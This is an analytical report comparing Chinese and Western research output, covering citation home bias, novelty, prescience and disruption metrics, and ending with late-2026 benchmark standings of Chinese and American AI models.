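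The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses a much broader definition and finds about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, all in English. Using whole counting, it gives China 17.8% of the papers, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. China's share is close to that of Europe and the United States together, so the two sources agree better than their headline figures suggest. The Stanford percentages are low because 39% of the papers have no known country. If those papers have the same mix of countries as the rest, China's share is about 29% and the American share about 12%.

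China received 20.6% of citations to AI papers, Europe 19.5% and the United States 12.6%. The United States still had more of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, with 46 to China's 41. In 2021 the figures were 64 and 33. Given how many papers each country published, an American paper was about 2.7 times as likely as a Chinese one to reach the 2024 list. The American advantage may shrink further, but it is the clearest sign in the AI counts that China's lead in volume does not extend to the most-cited papers.

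Patents show a similar pattern. Chinese applicants received 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024, but American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, compared with 29.8% for Chinese patents. This comparison somewhat favors the United States, because older patents have had more time to be cited and the American share of patents was much higher a decade ago.

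| Source | What it counts | Joint papers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI papers, 2024 | whole | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Stanford HAI | citations to AI papers, 2024 | whole | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Stanford HAI | 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | whole | 41 | 46 |
| NISTEP | most-cited 10%, natural science, 2022–24 | fractional | 40.6% | 14.4% |
| Wuhan University centre | basic research papers, 2024 | not stated | 32.6% | 18.9% |
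| Wuhan University centre | most-cited 0.1%, basic research, 2024 | apparently whole | 44.1% | 40.9% |

### Citations from home

Chinese papers receive most of their citations from other Chinese papers. According to a 2025 NISTEP analysis described in JST's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025), domestic citations rose from 41% to 67% of all citations to China's top-10% papers in ten years, while the equivalent US figure fell from 33% to 23%. In 2021–2023, about 40% of China's top-10% papers got at least 80% of their citations from other Chinese papers. Murakami and Igami (2025), who work on these statistics, argue that the rise of China and other developing countries has changed what the top-10% indicator means.

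Domestic citations alone do not explain China's lead. If NISTEP removed every Chinese paper that gets at least 80% of its citations from within China, China would still have about 50,000 top-10% papers a year. The United States would have about 38,000, even if American papers filled a quarter of the vacated places.

China's research influence abroad is much smaller than its total citations suggest. According to Hou and Li, in 2024 China had 32.6% of basic research papers and 20.8% of all citations, but only 9.5% of cross-border citations. Excluding domestic citations always lowers a large country's share, because its own researchers are the largest group of possible readers. But if researchers everywhere ignored nationality, a country with China's share of papers would still receive about a quarter of cross-border citations.

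### The case for a large home bias

Home bias is the tendency to cite work from one's own country more than the country's size would predict. In *Paper tiger?* (*Journal of International Economics*, 2025), Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay measured it for 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading English-language journals between 2000 and 2021. These articles received about 202 million citations. The economists divided each article, and each paper that cited it, among countries according to its authors' addresses.

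They then worked out what share of each country's citations came from home. China's was 57.2% and the American share 37.1%. A country that publishes many papers will have a high share even if its researchers are impartial, so the economists needed a benchmark. They imagined that citing papers chose what to cite without regard to nationality. Each country would then supply citations in proportion to its share of the world's papers. For country *i*, home bias is

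*H*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ,

where *H*ᵢ is the share of its citations that come from home and *P*ᵢ is its share of the world's papers. China's bias was 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any major country. Iran and India each had 23.2 and the United States had 15.9. China had the largest bias in 18 of 20 broad fields. The economists also applied the method to trade in goods and services, where China's home bias was among the lowest, and concluded that the cause lay in China's research environment.

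Finally, they reduced each country's home citations to the number the benchmark predicted. China's papers had received 16.9 million citations in all. The adjustment kept only about 26% of China's home citations, which cut the total to roughly 9.8 million. China fell from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

This ranking is a poor guide to China's current position because it adds up 22 years of citations. Over those years, China's share of articles in the 461 journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%, and it reached 42.5% in computer science. Treating every home citation above the benchmark as worthless is also severe, since some of them must be to the most relevant work.

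### The case for a small and shrinking one

Nan Deng (not the medallist Deng Yu), Ma and Liu (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*. They analysed about 45 million papers published between 1980 and 2025, with 1.8 billion citation links, and assigned each paper to the country of its first author's main institution.

To estimate how often Chinese papers would cite one another by chance, the researchers randomly rewired the citation network rather than using a benchmark based on size. In each of ten shuffles, a computer program changed which papers cited which, but kept every paper's publication year, number of references and number of citations received. The researchers then divided the real rate by the expected rate from these shuffles, so a result of 1 means no home bias.

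China's ratio was above 1, as were those of the other four countries studied, but it had been falling for about 15 years. Its ratio for citations received was low compared with the other four. Deng, Ma and Liu concluded that most of the rise in domestic citation came from the growth in Chinese publishing.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how bias is calculated. Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share from the real one, while Deng, Ma and Liu divide the real share by the expected one. Subtraction tends to make a growing country look more biased, and division less biased.

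Suppose that a Chinese paper is always five times as likely as a foreign paper to cite any given Chinese article. When China publishes 5% of the world's papers, about 21% of the citations to Chinese articles come from Chinese papers. The difference between these two shares is 16 percentage points, and their ratio is 4.2. When China publishes 30% of the world's papers, about 68% of the citations come from Chinese papers, so the difference is 38 points and the ratio is 2.3. Home bias more than doubles when measured by the difference and falls by nearly half when measured by the ratio, even though researchers have not changed their behaviour.

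A better measure for comparing countries of different sizes is the one held fixed in this example, the rate at which home papers cite a country's work divided by the rate at which foreign papers do. It can be calculated from the figures in *Paper tiger?*:

| Country | Citations from home | Share of papers | Difference (points) | Ratio | Home rate ÷ foreign rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
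| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | 15.5 | 20 |

China has the strongest home bias when it is measured as a difference, but India and Iran are well ahead of China on the other two measures. China is far above the United States on all three.

The studies also treat time differently. China's 14.9% share of papers is an average over 22 years, but most Chinese papers are recent, and so are the papers that cite them, so more than 14.9% of the papers that could have cited them were Chinese. Deng, Ma and Liu avoid this problem because their shuffling keeps publication years fixed. If the right figure for China were 25%, its ratio would fall from 3.8 to 2.3, and its home rate would fall from 7.6 to about four times the foreign rate. The American share of papers has been falling, so a similar correction would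 make the United States look more biased. At 18%, its home rate would be 2.7 times the foreign rate. These corrected shares are guesses, but they show how the gap between the two countries could shrink without disappearing. Qiu and colleagues compared countries within the same field and period, and China's bias still exceeded the average country's by about 29 percentage points.

The rewiring has its own weakness, because its baseline absorbs part of the home bias it is meant to detect. It keeps each paper's citation total, which already includes any extra citations from home. Suppose Chinese papers contain 30% of the world's references and send 60% of them to Chinese work, while foreign papers send 15% of theirs. Then 28.5% of all references go to Chinese work. The rewiring preserves that figure, so it predicts that Chinese papers will send 28.5% of their references to Chinese work. The ratio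 of actual to predicted is 2.1, although Chinese papers cite Chinese work at four times the rate of foreign papers.

The baseline for citations received avoids this problem because it depends on how many references Chinese papers contain, not on which countries' papers they cite. But it also limits how high the ratio can go, so a low ratio for China is partly due to its size. If 30% of all references come from Chinese papers, the ratio cannot exceed 3.3 even if Chinese articles receive no foreign citations, whereas a country that makes 2% of references could reach 50.

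Together, the two studies suggest that Chinese researchers cite Chinese work considerably more than foreign researchers do, probably by a wider margin than Americans favour American work, but that much of the recent rise in domestic citation reflects the number of papers China now publishes. The evidence that the underlying preference is shrinking is weak, because growth in the number of Chinese papers would lower the ratio even if the preference stayed the same.

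### When citing one's own country is justified

Researchers in a country that leads a field can be expected to cite each other often. If most of the good work on a kind of battery or camera comes from Chinese laboratories, a Chinese researcher who cites it is choosing the best sources. Deng, Ma and Liu acknowledge that this may explain some of the bias they measure, because their method adjusts for the number of papers but not for differences between fields.

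But leading a field should also attract foreign citations, and here China differs from the United States. American research has led many fields for decades, yet American top-10% papers get only 23% of their citations from home. Qiu and colleagues also found that, in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to be on the same topic as the article they cited. This suggests that some home citations have little to do with the subject. Qiu and colleagues mention possible motives, such as pleasing senior colleagues who review grants and promotions, but did not test them.

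### Foreign researchers who overlook Chinese work

Citations from abroad are biased in the opposite direction. In an earlier paper on elite chemists, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022, published in *Research Policy* in 2025), the same three economists found that American researchers cited articles from China only about half as often as articles from other countries. Among articles matched for quality, the Chinese ones still received about 28% fewer American citations.

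Chemistry is a revealing field to study because Chinese scientists have long excelled at it, so American chemists had good reason to follow their work. The matching is imperfect because statistical controls can't capture everything that makes a paper useful. Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Labour Economics*, also reported discrimination against Chinese-authored papers in economics.

If foreigners cite too little Chinese work, the home share of its citations rises, which can look like home bias even when Chinese researchers cite impartially. Suppose that researchers everywhere outside China, not only American chemists, gave Chinese papers 28% fewer citations than they deserved. Correcting for this would lower China's home share in *Paper tiger?* from 57% to about 49%, which is still far above any plausible benchmark. Neglect of this size could therefore explain part of the home bias but not most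 of it. The same correction would raise China's share of cross-border citations in the Wuhan study from 9.5% to about 13%.

Qiu and colleagues' adjusted ranking therefore places China too low, because it removes the excess citations from home without adding the missing ones from abroad. Raw citation counts place it too high, so its true rank is probably between the two.

### From attention to new fields

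Publication counts measure how much research a country does, and citations measure how much attention other researchers pay to it. By these standards, China is no longer a minor scientific power that copies work done elsewhere. Its researchers wrote 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. Citations from other countries to Chinese basic research also rose, from 34,000 in 1985 to 6.5 million in 2019, according to Hou and Li.

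A country can have a large share of citations without starting new fields, because people who follow a founder also cite one another. If one paper opens a line of research and 1,000 others extend it, the founding paper gets 1,000 citations but counts as only one highly cited paper. If 100 of the later papers collect 50 citations each, they may all reach the top 10%. A country whose researchers wrote all 100 but not the first would then have 100 times as many top papers as the founder's country. NISTEP's indicator would rank it far ahead, even though it fits the claim's description of a country that extends fields others started.

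China's 40.6% share of top-10% papers may include many founding papers or few, and statistics of this kind can't show which. The 100 most-cited AI papers are a better place to look than the top 10%, but they too can include papers cited for useful software, reviews or datasets rather than new ideas.

Citation counts are particularly weak evidence about AI companies, since closed laboratories publish little. According to Stanford HAI, companies alone produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 but only six in 2024. Yet they made more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025.

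## Measures of novelty and disruption

In the past decade, researchers have devised measures meant to separate founding papers from follow-up papers, and several groups have used them to compare countries. Some measures score a paper by how rarely earlier work had combined its elements, such as its keywords or the journals it cites. Others score a paper by how later papers cite it. Most of the comparisons cover all of science rather than AI alone, and they assign papers to countries by where the authors work, so their results describe researchers based in China.

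### Joining a topic early

The most direct test of the claim is *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at American universities. It covers tens of millions of articles published between 1990 and 2023, mainly from Web of Science, a large commercial database of research papers. A country scores highly on the paper's measure of emergence if its researchers work in topics that are already converging and growing fast. It scores highly on prescience, the measure closer to zero-to-one work, if they publish combinations of ideas that are surprising at the time and soon become routine.

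To find emerging topics, the researchers placed every keyword on a map. A program took random walks through the literature, moving from a keyword to a paper that used it and then to another keyword or author of that paper, and it placed keywords that often appeared on the same walk close together. The researchers defined an area as one keyword and its 24 nearest neighbours. For each year and each of 19 disciplines, they ranked the areas by how often authors used the central keyword, how fast its use had grown over five years, how well that growth fitted an exponential curve, and how quickly the 25 keywords had moved closer together over three years. They classed the 1% of areas with the best average rank as emerging. The map has some predictive power, since the likelihood that new research will combine two concepts rises by more than 800% once they come very close on it.

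Chinese scientists appear in nearly three times as many emerging areas as American scientists, with four times as many people in each. China's size explains part of this, but by 2018 a Chinese paper was also more likely to be in an emerging area than a paper from any other country or region in the comparison. The share of Chinese authors in emerging areas overtook the American and European shares about five years before the total number of Chinese authors matched the American and European totals.

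China's lead remained when Lockhart and colleagues repeated the analysis on OpenAlex, the free catalogue, and when they tried five rules for assigning a joint paper to a country. It also remained when they refitted the model without any papers from China, in case a topic looked important only because Chinese researchers had crowded into it. They call the skill "neither trivial nor merely imitative", since someone has to judge which young topics will grow. But the skill is in joining topics that other people have begun to form, so the finding fits the claim's account of China's strength.

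### Surprising at first, soon routine

Prescience starts from a model of which ingredients researchers are likely to combine. The model sorts ingredients into hidden topics and estimates the probability θ(*i*, *d*) that ingredient *i* belongs to topic *d*. For a paper with a given set of ingredients,

surprise = −log [ Σ over *d* of Π over *i* of θ(*i*, *d*) ].

The expression in brackets is the probability that all the ingredients belong to the same topic. The smaller it is, the larger the surprise. Lockhart and colleagues refitted the model for each year and calculated every paper's surprise for its publication year and for two years later. A paper's prescience is the amount by which its surprise fell over those two years.

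In an invented example with only two hidden topics, language and biology, a paper combines the keywords "protein" and "language model". In the year of publication, "protein" belongs to language with probability 0.02 and to biology with probability 0.98, and the values for "language model" are reversed. The probability that they share a topic is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.039, which gives a surprise of 3.24 using natural logarithms. Over the next two years, many biologists start using language models. "Language model" now belongs to language with probability 0.6 and to biology with probability 0.4, and the values for "protein" are 0.1 and 0.9. The shared probability is therefore 0.42 and the surprise is 0.87. The paper's prescience is the difference between the two surprises, 2.37. A paper that combined "protein" and "enzyme", both firmly in biology, would have started with a surprise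 of about 0.04, which could hardly fall.

The researchers calculated prescience separately for keywords, which describe a paper's content, and for the journals and conferences it cites, which show the disciplines it draws on. A paper counted as prescient if it was in the top 5% of its field. In earlier tests on biomedicine, physics and patents, the underlying model distinguished real combinations from random ones more than 95% of the time. Prescient papers were also much more likely to be highly cited than papers that were merely surprising.

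China has the largest share of papers with prescient keyword combinations, but its share of papers with prescient combinations of sources is smaller than that of the United States or Europe. A country's share depends on how much it publishes, while the claim is about how often its researchers do original work. Suppose China published 30% of the world's papers and the United States 15%, and that 4% of Chinese papers, 6% of American papers and 5% of all papers were prescient. China would then have 24% of the prescient papers and the United States 18%, although an American paper would be 1.5 times as likely to be prescient.

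Per paper, China, Japan and South Korea score somewhat lower than Western countries on keywords and much lower on sources. The gap in sources is widest among the highest-scoring papers. Chinese papers that do well on this measure are concentrated between the 90th and 95th percentiles, while American and European ones are over-represented in the top 1%. The top 1% is the more relevant group because founding results are rare.

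Refitting the model without a country's own papers barely changed the results for sources, but it lowered every country's prescience in keywords. This suggests that some new terms catch on mainly among researchers in the country that introduced them, so part of China's lead in keywords probably reflects vocabulary that spread within China.

Lockhart and colleagues also found that China led in emerging areas in most fields the American government considers strategically important. The United States kept an advantage in prescience, particularly in biomedicine and in the category that covers AI and machine learning.

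### How far to trust prescience

The researchers chose a two-year window because they wanted to know who leads now, and a longer window would have limited them to older papers. But the short window finds only ideas that spread quickly. Biologists ignored Mendel's experiments for 34 years, so his paper would have had no prescience by this measure.

Prescience also can't distinguish an original paper from a quick follow-up. A paper's first surprise score comes from a model of the whole year's research, so two papers that combine the same ingredients in the same year get the same score, even if one appeared in January and the other copied it in November. In AI, where follow-up papers can appear within weeks, many one-to-ten papers could qualify as prescient. This weakness would tend to raise the scores of a country with many quick followers, so it is unlikely to explain why China trails.

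The main analysis may also be biased against China because it covers only papers in English, when China has a large scientific literature in Chinese, and because it covers conferences poorly. The finding about AI is therefore based on a small part of the literature. The check with OpenAlex, which includes more conferences, gave a similar overall picture. But OpenAlex has no keywords chosen by authors. A program assigns its labels after publication, with hindsight, so they are less suitable for measuring what looked surprising at the time.

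The data end in 2023, before DeepSeek's V2 report and much of the rise in China's share of NeurIPS authors. The result therefore describes Chinese research from just before the models that made the country's laboratories famous.

A finding in the study's supplement does not fit the picture of cautious Chinese researchers. Some papers' combinations became less likely in the two years after publication, the opposite of prescience. Chinese researchers were over-represented on these papers, and Americans and Europeans were under-represented. Lockhart and colleagues conclude that Chinese research has higher variance, with more papers both ahead of the field and heading away from it. A country that avoided risk should have fewer of the second kind. But the finding may also reflect a research system that moves large numbers of people into popular topics and leaves some of them there as those topics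 fade.

Finally, the prescience gap measures reception as well as originality, because a combination becomes routine only if other people take it up. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that unusual work may be more likely to start a trend when it comes from a prestigious country. That could help the United States and Britain, though it would not explain why India does well on combinations of sources. If foreign researchers overlook Chinese papers, as American chemists seem to, some original Chinese combinations never get the chance to become routine.

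### Unusual ingredients

An earlier comparison, *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025), found China ahead of the United States. It classified almost 38 million journal articles published between 1950 and 2019, and compared countries from 1990 onwards. For every pair of journals that appeared in the same reference list, it compared how often the pair occurred with how often it would occur if the citations were shuffled at random. An article was novel if at least about a tenth of its journal pairs were rarer than expected by chance. A novel article was atypical if most of its other pairs were very common. In the 1990s, 7.85% of atypical articles were among the 5% most cited.

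Ke and colleagues divided each country's share of atypical articles by its share of all articles, so a score of 1 is average. China scored 1.31, the highest of 38 countries and regions, and the United States scored 1.07. 10.5% of Chinese articles were atypical, compared with 8.6% of American ones. For novel articles, the scores were almost equal, at 1.04 for China and 1.01 for the United States.

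This seems to contradict the finding on sources, since both studies examined combinations of cited journals. But Ke and colleagues used a much lower threshold, which counts about 38% of all articles as novel and 8% as atypical, whereas the largest prescience gap is in the top 1%. They also ranked all fields together, while Lockhart and colleagues ranked papers within each field. In the 2010s about 15% of chemistry papers were atypical, more than in any other discipline, and China publishes many chemistry papers. When Ke and colleagues examined each discipline separately, the United States was above the world average in all of them, while China was above it only in materials science, chemistry and computer science.

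The computer science result is the most relevant to AI and favours China, although the study left out conference papers. It suggests that Chinese computer scientists combine sources in unusual ways at least as often as others do. But Ke and colleagues did not test whether those combinations later became central to the field, which is what prescience requires. The two results are compatible if Chinese researchers try many unusual combinations but fewer of them catch on.

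### The disruption index

Another group of measures depends on what happens after publication. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the disruption index in 2017 to find patents that made earlier technology obsolete, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. It divides later papers into three groups. *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The index is

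*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

The disruption index, *D*, runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it but not the work it built on. It scores low if they cite both, and it then counts as consolidating earlier work. For example, if 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite it together with its references and 60 cite only the references, *D* is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while a paper presenting the human genome scores −0.017.

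A paper with only three citations can score more than three times as high on the disruption index as the average Nobel Prize-winning paper. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) imagine a paper that two later papers cite without citing its references and one cites together with them, while no later paper cites the references alone. Its score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, while the average for 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers is about 0.1.

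The formula also gives odd results for papers that score below zero, as Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, explain. Citations that go only to a paper's references are meant to lower its score, since they show that people still use the older work. In the example above, another 100 of them would cut *D* from 0.2 to 0.1. But if *F* were 10 and *B* were 30, the same 100 citations would raise *D* from −0.2 to −0.1, making the paper look less consolidating because more later papers cited only its references.

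Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, defend the index but narrow its meaning. In their view it measures whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference. They show that *D* is roughly

*d* / (1 + *b*),

where *d* is (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B*) and *b* is the number of citations to the paper's most-cited reference divided by the number to the paper itself. The median value of *b* in their data is 119, so nearly all papers score close to zero. Only about 1% of papers receive more citations than their most-cited reference.

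The formula makes it very hard for a paper that cites a classic to score high. Suppose a new AI paper cites the transformer paper, which has 100 times as many citations. Even if no paper cites both the new paper and any of its references, so that *d* is 1, the new paper will score only about 0.01. An equally good paper that cited nothing famous could score many times higher, so the index depends partly on the choice of references.

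Replacing earlier work is a real form of progress. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA replaced an incorrect rival model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, which was its most-cited reference. Among very disruptive papers with more than 100 citations, Lin and colleagues found that 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with an expected 1.4% if the pairing were random. But researchers can also open a new field without replacing an old answer, or do outstanding work that confirms one. A 1995 paper that reported creating a Bose–Einstein condensate, a predicted state of matter, in a gas of sodium atoms helped to win a Nobel Prize but has a disruption score of −0.58.

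Tests of the index against expert opinion disagree. Lin and colleagues reanalysed a survey in which 20 scholars made 190 nominations of disruptive and consolidating papers, and found that the index agreed well with the scholars' choices. Gebhart and Funk (Funk helped to invent the index) reported in *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) that it generally ranks papers behind the physics Nobel Prize only slightly above the median paper. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) covers 302 Nobel-winning papers from all the sciences. After the analysis controlled for citations and an alternative measure, the index did not significantly predict which papers had won.

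The survey is a weak test because the organisers gave respondents definitions and examples of the two kinds of paper, and people asked for extreme cases tend to name famous ones. The index seems to identify some landmark papers, but that does not make it reliable for scoring the millions of ordinary papers that determine a country's average. Leibel and Bornmann advise against using it to evaluate research until its meaning is clearer.

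### Three verdicts on China

Researchers have compared China with other countries at least three times using the index or a related measure and have reached different conclusions.

| Comparison | What it measures | Finding on China |
|---|---|---|
| Lockhart and colleagues | papers in the top 5% of their field, using citations from the first five years | largest share of such papers by 2018, but a falling rate per paper |
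| Deng and colleagues | "persistent disruption", a two-part score | converging with Western countries |
| Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans | papers with a score above zero | a young workforce, which tends to be more disruptive |

Deng and colleagues, who also argued that China's home bias is shrinking, changed the formula. They compare a paper with each of its references separately, using the same kind of fraction, and average the results to get its "reference disruption". Repeating the calculation with each later paper that cites it gives its "citation disruption", which is low if later work has not replaced it. A persistently disruptive paper breaks with its sources and then remains a foundation for others. China's reference disruption has been rising since 2000 and approaching that of Western countries. Its papers still lag as foundations for later work, though the gap is narrowing.

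The first part of the new measure, reference disruption, is easy to raise because it averages over references. Suppose a paper has 20 citations and two references, a classic that 1,000 other papers cite and an obscure article that ten others cite. Eight of the 20 citing papers also cite the classic, and none cites the obscure article. The original index is (12 − 8)/1,030, or about 0.004, assuming that no paper outside the 20 cites both references. In the new measure, the score against the classic is also about 0.004, but the score against the obscure article is 20/30, or 0.67, and the average is 0.34. The obscure reference makes the new score more than 80 times as high as the original index. If Chinese authors now cite more recent or lightly cited work than they used to, their reference disruption will rise even if their ideas are no more original. Deng and colleagues did not test for this.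 Their second part, which measures whether a paper lasts as a foundation, is closer to the zero-to-one question, and on that part they too find China behind.

The third comparison comes from a study of ageing that Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published in *Science* in May 2026. Evans also worked on the emergence and prescience study. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, a University of Chicago release, that they followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. Older scientists made more unusual combinations of existing work but were less likely to displace it. The age of the work they cited rose by about a month for every year of their careers. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) found in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an early version covering more fields and years, that older scientists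 were also more likely to criticise the work of younger ones.

The *Science* article extended this to countries, stating that those with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work than those with older ones, such as the United States. If that were right, it would count directly against the claim, and the many students in their twenties at Chinese AI laboratories would be a reason to expect originality.

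### Iraq, Nigeria and China

Larrègue and Gingras checked the country comparison using Cui and colleagues' public data. The published chart labelled only some countries. When Larrègue and Gingras added the missing names, Iraq came first, with 57.5% of its papers scoring above zero, and Nigeria second, with 56%. India was 26th with 34.3%, and China was 66th with 26.9%.

Career length can't explain this ranking. The average researcher had been publishing for 5.2 years in Iraq, 5.4 in China and 5.5 in Nigeria, yet Iraqi and Nigerian papers were about twice as likely as Chinese ones to score above zero. Larrègue and Gingras suggest three explanations. Iraqi and Nigerian scientists may make breakthroughs at a very high rate, though neither author seems to believe this. The index may reflect referencing habits unrelated to originality, or it may be high where later authors replace internationally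 known references with local ones.

The second reading is likely, because a score above zero is easy to get. A paper with a single citation scores above zero if the citing paper cites none of the same references. Papers from outside the main centres of research tend to have few citations, often from people working on something different. The ten highest-ranked countries published an average of 1,836 papers each, and the ten lowest-ranked averaged 27,196. Across all countries, though, the correlation between number of papers and disruption was weak, at about −0.2.

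The third reading is a particular problem for China. If Chinese authors cite a Chinese paper and leave out the foreign work behind it, the paper's disruption score will rise even though it hasn't replaced any idea. A strong home bias could therefore make a country look more disruptive than it is, or less disruptive if its researchers tend to cite each other's sources along with each other's papers. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

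### Why the verdicts differ

The three comparisons use different standards for disruptive papers. Cui and colleagues set the threshold just above zero, while Lockhart and colleagues counted the top 5% of each field. China's share fell when Lockhart and colleagues counted only the top 1%, so its disruptive papers are less common at the very top, as are its prescient papers. Their account of the threshold is not entirely clear, because the text of the supplement ranks China behind the United States and Europe in disruptive papers, while a figure caption ranks it ahead.

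The length of the citation window may be just as important. Lockhart and colleagues counted citations from the first five years after publication. Lin and colleagues recommend at least ten, because disruptive papers usually take longer to gain recognition. In one of their examples, larger teams appeared to write more disruptive papers when citations were counted over five years, but smaller teams did when the window was longer than ten. No one knows whether a longer window would change China's position, and for papers published since 2016 it is too early to find out.

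The comparisons also credit joint papers to countries differently. Lockhart and colleagues use whole counting, which gives each contributing country full credit, while Deng and colleagues credit only the first author's country. Lockhart and colleagues found that the counting method made little difference to their main trends, so it probably explains less of the disagreement than the formula does.

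These differences are too large for the disruption comparisons to show whether China is more or less original than other countries. The one finding that could settle the question in China's favour, the link between young workforces and disruption, is not supported by its own data.

### Splitting disruption in two

*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) offers a reason for the index's strange results. Fang and Evans found that the original index rewards two kinds of influence. Some papers become foundations, and later authors cite them together with the many studies that built on them. Others become tools, and later authors cite them without the studies that followed because they only want to use the tool. About 74% of the citations the index treats as disruptive are of the second kind, which Fang and Evans call generalizing.

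They illustrate the difference with the references in the transformer paper. The paper discusses the long short-term memory network, an older design for processing text, together with several later versions of it, so that citation is foundational. It cites layer normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, only in passing and as a component, so that citation is generalizing.

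A paper's foundation score is the proportion of its citations that are foundational. In 2024, about 2% of the average paper's citations were foundational, compared with 38% that were generalizing. The foundation score was better than the disruption index at identifying Nobel-winning papers, other prize-winning papers and papers that introduced new concepts.

By this measure, the United States and Britain lead in foundational work, while France and Germany do well at extending existing foundations. Since the early 2000s, China and India have become leading producers of generalizing work, which includes reviews, software, datasets and methods that people in many fields can use. This roughly fits the claim. But the ranking uses national averages across all fields, and these averages are based on a type of citation that makes up 2% of the total, so small changes in how people write reference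 lists could shift them.

Generalizing work also isn't the same as imitation, and a general tool can be zero-to-one work. Fang and Evans use the attention mechanism as a model case of generalizing work, because researchers took it from translation into computer vision and biology. On average, though, generalizing papers are less likely to win major prizes.

The split also weakens the argument about age. Fang and Evans found that older scientists write slightly more foundational papers and far fewer generalizing ones. If so, much of the "disruption" of younger scientists comes from work that others cite as a tool, and a young workforce does not by itself indicate that a country will found new fields.

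### Which results hold up

China's lead in emerging areas is the best-supported national finding. It appears in two databases, both per paper and in total, and holds when China's own papers are excluded. The next strongest is the American and European advantage in prescient combinations of sources, which also holds when each country's own papers are excluded and grows towards the top 1%. This advantage is the main statistical support for the claim that China lags in "zero-to-one" breakthroughs, but it covers only English papers up to 2023 and ideas that spread within two years. The foundation scores are also consistent with this claim. There is less evidence for AI in particular because the main database has few conference papers.

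These two pieces of support are less independent than they look, because James Evans co-wrote both, as well as the ageing study, and all three rely on similar citation or keyword data. A study of AI conference papers by a separate group would be a stronger test. The only result on unusual combinations from outside Evans's circle of collaborators, by Ke and colleagues, favours China, but it uses a looser standard and does not consider whether the combinations caught on.

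Governments also paid for the two most prominent national comparisons. The US National Science Foundation, Air Force and defence research agency DARPA supported the work on emergence and prescience, which found that the West launches new trends. A Chinese state project to prepare innovation strategy for the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, together with a Shandong provincial fund, supported the work by Deng and colleagues, which found that China is catching up in disruption. The funding does not make either finding wrong, and the American-funded researchers also reported a large Chinese lead that their sponsors would not have welcomed. But with so many possible formulas, time windows and ways of dividing credit, a team can make reasonable choices that lead to the answer it expected. The best protection is for other teams to repeat the work with different choices, which no one outside the group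 that devised the prescience measure has yet done for that measure.

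## Models and methods from Chinese laboratories

The novelty data end in 2023. For later years, the best evidence is the performance of Chinese models and the methods their developers published. Performance shows how close the laboratories are to the frontier. Judging originality requires tracing where each method came from and how others used it.

### Where the models stood in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into one index. When it introduced the current version on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 46. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 each scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model.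 Alibaba's Qwen models were not among the leaders.

American laboratories moved further ahead within weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor but still trailed Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon then took third place with a score of 61. By that point, Kimi K3.1 Pro was more than 15 points behind the leader.

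On the previous version of the index, the same model scored 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Among the rivals listed in Willison's (2026) *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, only Opus 5.5, with 58, was clearly better, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. The gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12 because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, and 60% of the new index relies on questions or answers that developers can't see. One explanation is that Chinese developers had tuned their models to public tests. Another is that the new version gives more weight to research science and specialist knowledge, where Kimi is weak. It scored 34% on a test of scientific work, against GPT-6 Astra's 63%, but ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test that appears in both versions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also lost ground in the change, so the drop was not limited to Chinese models.

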